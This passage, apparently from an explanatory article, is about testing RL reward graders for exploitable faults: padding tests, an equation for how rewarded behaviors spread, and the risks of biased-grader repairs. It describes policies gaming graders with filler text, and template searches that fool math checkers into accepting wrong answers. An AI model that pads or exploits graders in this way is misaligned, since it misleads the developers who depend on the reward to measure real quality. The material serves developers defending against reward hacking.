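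That sentence is filler, but the policy wrote it in place of a solution, so a test that only adds text would not have found the problem. Cutting solutions down to their opening line would probably have exposed it. The researchers scored each solution by its worst step, the same rule under which Cheng and colleagues' policies ended up writing "Thank you." The control with a different question did give a warning, because this grader's score often stayed high. The policy was also too weak to have much chance of earning reward honestly on such hard problems, so a stronger one might not have collapsed as quickly.

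A test can also miss rare score increases from the kinds of padding it covers. If none of 200 padded responses score higher, the true share could still be about 1.5%. At that rate, 16 independent attempts have a 21% chance of producing at least one inflated response, and a training run may include hundreds of thousands of attempts.

**Small gains.** Reflection AI, an AI developer, gives an equation for how a behavior spreads during training in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026):

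growth rate of the log-odds ≈ 2 × c × g × π × (1 − π)

Here π is the share of responses that show the behavior, and the log-odds are the logarithm of π ÷ (1 − π). The advantage g is how much higher the behavior's reward is than that of the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group of responses. The constant c depends on the training recipe. Any behavior with a positive g becomes more common, even if g is very small.

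If the gain g stays constant, halving it doubles the time a behavior takes to spread. A small gain may therefore do little harm in a short run, but a longer run gives it more time to take effect. Padding that starts in 1% of responses takes about eight times as long to reach half of them as padding that starts in 10%, and a policy can't learn from padding it never produces.

The researchers estimated c from one training run and used it to predict how much various rewards would rise across 318 runs. The predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. The equation also predicted whether misbehaviors would grow or shrink under different reward functions, which helped the researchers suppress excessive templates and needless formatting. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers another framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common.

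Before training, a developer can check for padding by sampling a few dozen groups of responses from the policy. The samples show how often the policy already pads and whether its padded responses score higher than the others. The developer still needs to test padded copies of responses, because naturally longer responses may also contain more information.

**Unfamiliar text.** Two graders can agree on every response in a test but disagree on the text a policy writes after a thousand training steps. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no score on a fixed set of responses can show whether repairing a biased grader removed the bias, shifted the policy towards another bias or overcorrected. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every response.

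They also show the problem in training. A length penalty shortened a small model's responses but made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. A developer who fixes a failed padding test by subtracting points for length could cause similar damage, even though the grader then passes the test.

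Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing repairs on text that has already been optimized. The tester takes at least two policies and either trains them against the grader or picks the highest-scoring of many samples, then checks correctness and looks for changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. Reflection AI argues that only fresh human judgments of the trained policy's responses can reliably show when reward no longer matches human preference. It also found that LLM judges become less reliable as their input gets longer, so a test on short answers is weak evidence about a policy that may learn to write very long ones.

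### What a cheap test can still catch

Despite these objections, a cheap test still catches gross faults before anyone pays for a training run. With only a few simple edits to pad solutions, Gao and colleagues reproduced the fault that had ruined their policy. Ray's experiments suggest that gross faults are also easy to find. A random search through a fixed set of answer templates tricked a faulty mathematics checker within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, and within four in all 100. Ray had planted those faults, so real ones may take longer to find. But math-verify, a widely available checker, also accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray's stricter rules counted as wrong.

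If a grader fails the padding test, the developer therefore has good reason to change the grader or the way it combines scores. If it passes, the developer can move on to an automatic search and then a short trial run, the order that Tiwari and colleagues follow. During the trial, the developer should compare the reward with a separate measure of quality and repeat the padding test on the policy's latest responses. Even a trial can end too soon to catch a failure, since Gao and colleagues' policy with standardized step scores collapsed only after a delay.
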